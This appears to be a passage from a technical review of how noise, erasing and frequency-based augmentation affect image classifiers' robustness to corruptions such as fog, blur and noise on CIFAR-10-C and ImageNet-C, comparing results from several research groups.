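To place a corruption on the frequency scale, Yin and colleagues subtract the clean image x from the corrupted image C(x) and ask how much of the difference is fine detail:

$$\text{high-frequency share}=\frac{\|H(C(x)-x)\|^2}{\|C(x)-x\|^2}$$

H is a high-pass filter, and they average the share over the test images and all five severities. On CIFAR-10 the filter keeps only waves with at least 3 cycles both across and down, which is 729 of the 1,024 positions, so white noise has a share of about 0.71. (A wave with 10 cycles across and none down counts as low, which is another example of how loosely the field uses the word.)

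Reducing contrast pulls every pixel towards the image's average brightness, so the difference between the original and the altered image is spread across frequencies in the same proportions as the original. If the original's spectrum followed an exact 1/f² law, roughly a quarter of that difference would be at high frequencies. Fog also changes mostly low frequencies. Blur removes fine detail, so a larger share of the change it makes is at high frequencies.

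Yin and colleagues then plotted each model's change in accuracy from the baseline model against these shares. For the model trained with Gaussian noise, the fitted line slopes upwards, so the model tended to gain accuracy on corruptions with a high share and lose accuracy on those with a low share. The line also slopes upwards for an adversarially trained model and for a model whose inputs pass through a low-pass filter, which removes all frequencies above 7 cycles in either direction during both training and testing. The table gives accuracy on some of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, averaged over severities.

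| | Baseline | Gaussian augmentation | Low-pass filter in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Shot noise (grain from low light) | 68% | 92% | 74% |
| Impulse noise (random extreme pixels) | 54% | 83% | 60% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 92% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 88% |
| Defocus blur | 85% | 84% | 91% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 86% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 82% |
| Contrast loss | 82% | 57% | 69% |

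The results broadly fit the heat maps. Gaussian augmentation greatly improved accuracy on noise but reduced it on fog and low contrast by much more than the slight drop in clean accuracy can explain. On ImageNet, similarly, accuracy rose from 45 to 70 per cent on Gaussian noise but fell from 57 to 47 per cent on fog and from 44 to 36 per cent on low contrast.

Frequency sensitivity explains the blur results less well, probably because defocus removes fine detail and so tests a model's reliance on that detail rather than its sensitivity to it. The noise-trained model did no better than the baseline on defocus and worse on motion blur. Its large gain on glass blur fits this explanation, since glass blur swaps neighbouring pixels, which adds false detail as well as removing real detail. But the model also gained 6 points on Gaussian blur, which only removes detail, so the distinction between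 reliance and sensitivity does not explain every result.

### A filter does not replace training on noise

The filtered model tests the frequency explanation more strictly because waves above its cutoff cannot affect its output at all, whereas the noise-trained model only became less sensitive to them. Filtering raised accuracy on shot noise by only 7 points, compared with 25 for noise training. If insensitivity to fine detail were the main reason noise training helps against noise, the two gains should be similar.

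Part of the reason is that pixel noise has energy at every frequency, even when it is described as high-frequency. The CIFAR-10 filter lets through 225 of the 1,024 frequency positions, and therefore about 22 per cent of the energy of white noise. But on ImageNet, Yin and colleagues' filter lets through only about 4 per cent. The filtered model's accuracy still fell from 71 per cent on clean images to 49 per cent on images with Gaussian noise, while the noise-trained model's accuracy fell only from 74 to 70 per cent.

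Noise training must therefore do more than make a network rely less on fine detail. The network may also learn to tolerate the noise that remains at lower frequencies, for instance by averaging over larger areas or by using patterns that noise rarely produces. A Fourier heat map would show some of this tolerance.

The filter did better than noise training on every kind of blur in the table. This is unsurprising, because blur removes fine detail, and a model that has never received fine detail cannot depend on it.

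A filter that works the other way gave mixed support for the frequency account. Yin and colleagues removed only the waves that run straight across or straight down the image, and its average brightness. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 57 to 65 per cent on fog and from 44 to 49 per cent on low contrast, and lowered it on noise, as the frequency account predicts. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of filter lowered accuracy on all fifteen corruptions, though far more on noise than on fog.

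### Corruption scores with and without noise

Gaussian noise is one of the standard test corruptions, so the overall score can overstate the robustness of a model trained with it. Lopes and colleagues therefore also report the mean corruption error (mCE) without the noise corruptions. Errors in the table are relative to their own baseline model, which scores 1. The last column is calculated from the other two columns or from their scores for single corruptions.

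| | mCE | Without noise | Noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet** | | | |
| Cutout, 12 pixels | 1.265 | 1.185 | 1.59 |
| Cutout, 16 pixels | 1.002 | 0.953 | 1.20 |
| Gaussian | 0.887 | 0.995 | 0.46 |
| Patch Gaussian | 0.797 | 0.858 | 0.55 |
| **ImageNet, ResNet-50** | | | |
| Cutout, 60 pixels | 1.007 | 1.005 | 1.01 |
| Gaussian | 0.898 | 0.991 | 0.62 |
| Patch Gaussian | 0.872 | 0.969 | 0.58 |

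On ImageNet, as on CIFAR-10, Gaussian augmentation barely improved average performance on corruptions other than noise, because gains on some were nearly cancelled by losses on others. For example, error fell by 8 per cent on frost but rose by 7 per cent on fog.

Patch Gaussian, which confines the noise to a random square, kept more of its gain on corruptions other than noise. These twelve corruptions accounted for more than half of its improvement on CIFAR-10, but less than a fifth on ImageNet. On ImageNet, it also made slightly fewer errors than the baseline on fog (0.978 times as many) and low contrast (0.956), while full-image noise made more (1.073 and 1.051). Fog and low contrast are low-frequency corruptions, so training can improve robustness at high frequencies without reducing it at low ones.

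Hendrycks and colleagues found the same thing on ImageNet-C with their patches of uniform noise. The mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 80.6 to 74.3, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. Without the three noise corruptions, it still fell from about 80.8 to 75.8. The score for fog did not change.

The difference between the two Cutout rows for CIFAR-10 is more likely to come from variation between training runs than from patch size, since each row is a single model and four more pixels can hardly remove a fifth of the errors. With the larger Shake-Shake network, Cutout lowered the mCE to 0.946 at a width of 7 pixels and 0.912 at 16. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10-C, Cutout raised the average error from 29.0 to 30.2 per cent, with no meaningful change for the Wide ResNet. Cutout thus has no reliable effect on corruption robustness. This agrees with its heat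 map, which looks much like the baseline's.

Robustness to noise also depends on details that a broad label such as "high-frequency" leaves out. Lopes and colleagues tested the same ResNet-50 models on ImageNet-C with and without the extra JPEG compression used in the released files. Gaussian augmentation cut the error on shot noise by about 37 per cent without the compression, but by only 6 per cent with it. JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks and discards the weakest frequency components in each, so the remaining noise is no longer independent from pixel to pixel. Training on independent noise apparently helps little against this correlated noise.

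### Two scores for a similar model

Yin and colleagues report an mCE of 0.98 for their noise-trained Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C, a much weaker result than the 0.887 above. Both papers use the same architecture and maximum noise level, and four researchers worked on both.

Yin and colleagues use speckle noise and Gaussian blur where the standard list has Gaussian noise and frost. This cannot be the whole explanation, because even if their model had made no errors on Gaussian noise and frost, swapping them in would only lower its score to 0.91. Something else must also have differed, such as the trained models or how the researchers generated the test images.

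On the noise corruptions, Yin and colleagues' model scores about 0.30 and Lopes and colleagues' model about 0.46, where lower is better. On the other corruptions, the scores are about 1.15 and 0.995. Yin and colleagues' model gained more on noise and lost more elsewhere, which hints that it may have trained on somewhat stronger noise.

The mCE also magnifies differences on easy corruptions, because it averages ratios. Yin and colleagues' baseline mislabelled only 10 per cent of foggy images and their noise-trained model 28 per cent, so fog enters the average as a ratio of 2.8. Low contrast enters as 2.4. As a result, the mCE fell by only 2 per cent, while the plain average error over all fifteen corruptions fell by a quarter, from 22.7 to 17.1 per cent. Whether Gaussian augmentation makes a CIFAR-10 model more robust depends a good deal on which average one uses.

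### Noise with the spectrum of fog

If frequency explained robustness in general, low-frequency noise in training should protect a model against low-frequency corruptions. Yin and colleagues tested this by building "fog noise". They measured how strongly the fog corruption typically changes each wave, then drew random waves of matching strength:

$$\varepsilon=\sum_{i,j}n_{i,j}\,U_{i,j},\qquad n_{i,j}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2)$$

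Here U is the single wave at position (i,j), and σ at that position comes from the fog. A Wide ResNet trained on this noise became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on actual fog fell at every severity.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96% | 95% | 94% | 91% | 74% |
| Trained with fog noise | 91% | 87% | 81% | 72% | 46% |

The model lost 5 points in the mildest fog, which suggests that it was also somewhat worse on clean images, but that cannot explain the 28 points it lost in the heaviest fog. This result is the clearest failure of the frequency account, because the training changed the heat map as intended, yet robustness fell instead of rising.

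Yin and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than the broad structure of a scene, because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. This is reasonable, but it mainly explains why training on low-frequency noise hurts performance. Training on fog noise also fails to help with real fog because the noise resembles fog only in its average strength at each frequency.

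One thing that a match in strength leaves out is phase, the position of each wave's crests. Haze makes a scene paler, whereas random waves leave dark blotches as often as light ones. The more important omission is probably the way fog depends on the image behind it. A simple model of fog blends the image with a pale haze h, in proportions 1−t and t:

$$C(x)=(1-t)\,x+t\,h,\qquad C(x)-x=t\,h-t\,x$$

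The second part of the difference, −tx, is a scaled copy of the image with its sign reversed. Adding it weakens every wave in the image by the same fraction and never turns a crest into a trough. Noise of the same strength is unrelated to the image and can strengthen or weaken each wave.

In the example of cats and trucks, the low wave had a label signal of ±1 and natural variation with a variance of 1, and on its own it classified 84 per cent of images correctly. Suppose that fog with t = 0.5 halves this wave and that the haze itself adds nothing at that frequency. Cats now average +0.5 and trucks −0.5, and the standard deviation has also halved, so the sign of the wave is as informative as before and accuracy stays at 84 per cent. The average energy of this change is 0.5. Independent noise with the same average energy, and so a variance of 0.5, lowers accuracy to 79 per cent and makes the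 best weight for the low wave a third smaller.

Training on the noise therefore teaches a model to rely less on broad patterns, although fog only makes them fainter. The linear example explains why this would not help, but not why it hurts. Weakening every wave by the same fraction doesn't change the sign of a linear model's score, so its answer stays the same. A nonlinear network could do worse because it has learned to treat weak patterns as noise, and fog makes every pattern weak. The frequency account attributes the poor results of ordinary Gaussian augmentation on low-contrast images to low-frequency energy, but this explanation would cover them too. Testing noise-trained models on images with only their high frequencies faded would help separate the two explanations.

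### Adversarial attacks and steered networks

Removing fine detail from images, for example by JPEG compression, failed as a defence against adversarial attacks. Several researchers proposed such defences when many thought of these attacks as a high-frequency problem. Yin and colleagues found that attacks on an ordinary model were spread evenly across frequencies, which suggests that the defences failed because an attacker who loses the high frequencies can still use the rest.

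After adversarial training, the image changes that fool a network shift towards low frequencies. Shao and colleagues examined whether this shift is what makes a network robust. They studied networks trained with a different method that also pushes their internal responses to resemble activity recorded in areas of the human visual cortex. These networks withstand attacks better than ordinary ones, and more so when the recordings come from an area late in the brain's visual processing. Shao and colleagues used the spectrum of successful attacks to estimate which frequencies each network was sensitive to.

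Among ten networks, those whose sensitivity had shifted more into the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image were more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Noise in this band disturbs people's recognition of objects the most. The correlation was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles and −0.81 for the highest band, from 56 to 112 cycles. Taken alone, these correlations would suggest that frequency sensitivity explains robustness very well.

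Shao and colleagues then changed the frequencies directly. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 50 ImageNet classes and replaced 30 or 50 per cent of the training images with versions in which only a chosen band was intact. Outside the band they scrambled the phase but kept every wave's strength. For a wave with phase φ and a random phase φ_r, the new phase is

$$\phi'=\angle\left(M e^{i\phi}+(1-M)e^{i\phi_r}\right)$$

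where ∠ takes the angle of a complex number, and M is 1 inside the band and 0 well outside it, with a gradual transition. The scrambled waves still have the energy of a photograph but no longer line up into edges or textures, so a network can learn little about the object from them. The spectra of later attacks confirmed that sensitivity had moved into the intended bands.

Steering networks to low frequencies improved robustness modestly at most, though according to the description of the methods, every steered network was comparable to the baseline or worse. The networks steered to low frequencies gained much less robustness than the brain-guided networks, even though their sensitivity shifted much more. Steering to the human band made networks less robust than the baseline, and replacing more of the images reduced robustness further. Steering to both bands at once also reduced robustness.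 When the researchers instead scrambled only one band, scrambling the human band did less harm than scrambling the lowest frequencies.

The linear account helps explain the direction of these effects. In that account, a model that depends on frequencies below 3.5 cycles can have smaller weights, and so be less affected by an attack, than one that depends on the fainter waves at 28 to 56 cycles. But it does not explain why the brain-guided networks became so much more robust after so small a shift. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift is mostly a by-product of learning representations more like those of the brain.

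This experiment is better evidence about causes than the correlation is, but the scrambled images also change training in ways unrelated to the chosen band, because they look unlike any photograph and may make up half of the training set. Shao and colleagues also point out that frequency preferences in the brain may arise from its structure rather than from the images it receives. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues had found that a fixed blurring layer in front of a network improved its robustness, although such a layer also interferes with the calculations that many attacks use. Tolerance of attacks is also a different property from tolerance of fog or camera noise. The adversarially trained Wide ResNet of Lopes and colleagues had an mCE of 1.049, slightly worse than the baseline's.

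### Noise and erasing in current training

Most recent training methods apply a varied mix of image changes, which improves corruption robustness more than noise or erasing alone. Yin and colleagues already found this with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of operations such as rotation and colour changes. Even without the brightness and contrast operations, which overlap with the test corruptions, the AutoAugment model had an mCE of 0.64 on CIFAR-10-C and beat the baseline on every corruption except pixelation. Its accuracy reached 95 per cent on fog and 86 per cent on impulse noise. On ImageNet, the AutoAugment model's heat map had a larger area of low error around the centre than that of the baseline or the noise-trained model, which is consistent with the robustness scores. But varied training could reduce frequency sensitivity and improve robustness without one causing the other.

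*Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Siedel, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether noise and erasing still help when added to such a mix. It used TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen operation at a random strength to each image. The table gives accuracy for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. The corrupted images cover 19 types of corruption, and the plain models were trained with flips but no crops.

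| | Clean, alone | Corrupted, alone | Clean, with TrivialAugment | Corrupted, with TrivialAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 93.9% | 73.0% | 96.4% | 86.8% |
| Random Erasing | 94.9% | 74.2% | 96.6% | 87.5% |
| Gaussian | 91.7% | 83.3% | 95.5% | 91.0% |
| Patch Gaussian | 94.3% | 81.4% | 96.3% | 91.0% |

The methods rank in the same order that Lopes and colleagues reported in 2019, this time in repeated runs by a different group. Noise over the whole image lowers clean accuracy, while noise in patches does not. Erasing improves clean accuracy but adds little robustness. TrivialAugment reduces the differences but doesn't remove them. The gains were smaller on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. Gaussian noise alone raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 22.3 to 23.9 per cent, and Random Erasing lowered it to 20.8 per cent.

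These scores do not show whether the added noise helps against corruptions other than noise. Four of the 19 corruptions are kinds of noise, and a rise of about 20 points on each of those would account for the whole gain from 86.8 to 91.0 per cent. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* describes noise in training as useful against high-frequency corruptions in particular. Its own method uses synthetic training images, many of them restyled to look like paintings, and reached 93.5 per cent on CIFAR-10-C when combined with TrivialAugment.

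The loss of accuracy on fog and low contrast may depend on how often a model trains on noise. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) added noise to every image in some passes through the training set and to none in the others. The figures below are for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and the corrupted version of that dataset.

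| Passes with Gaussian noise, out of 100 | Clean error | Error on corruptions other than noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 47.1% |
| 20 | 25.0% | 42.8% |
| 50 | 28.3% | 41.5% |
| All | 43.4% | 51.9% |

The model did worse on the other corruptions when trained with noise in every pass, but better with noise in only half of the passes. The model that always trained on noise already mislabelled so many clean images that corruption could add fewer errors. Its error rose by only 8.5 points from clean to corrupted images, compared with 21.4 for the model trained without noise. Much of its poor score therefore reflects a general loss of accuracy, and the noise level was evidently severe.

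Wiemann and colleagues found that training with occasional noise lowered error on ImageNet-C's fog and low-contrast images for both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. On fog, error fell from 87.3 to 86.5 per cent for the ResNet-50 and from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent for the transformer. These error rates are far above those in the other studies, so they are useful only for comparisons within the paper. The networks had also completed ordinary training before the noise began. Cutout lowered the ResNet-50's average error by about one point and made no difference to the transformer's.

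The transformer improved on both fog and noise, which should not happen if the two were at opposite ends of a fixed trade-off. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that Gaussian noise hides faint, large-scale features from a transformer and so pushes it towards finer, local ones. Noise had the opposite effect on a convolutional network in the 2019 heat maps. They base their suggestion on maps of where the transformer attends in a few pictures, and a Fourier heat map of the same model would test it directly.
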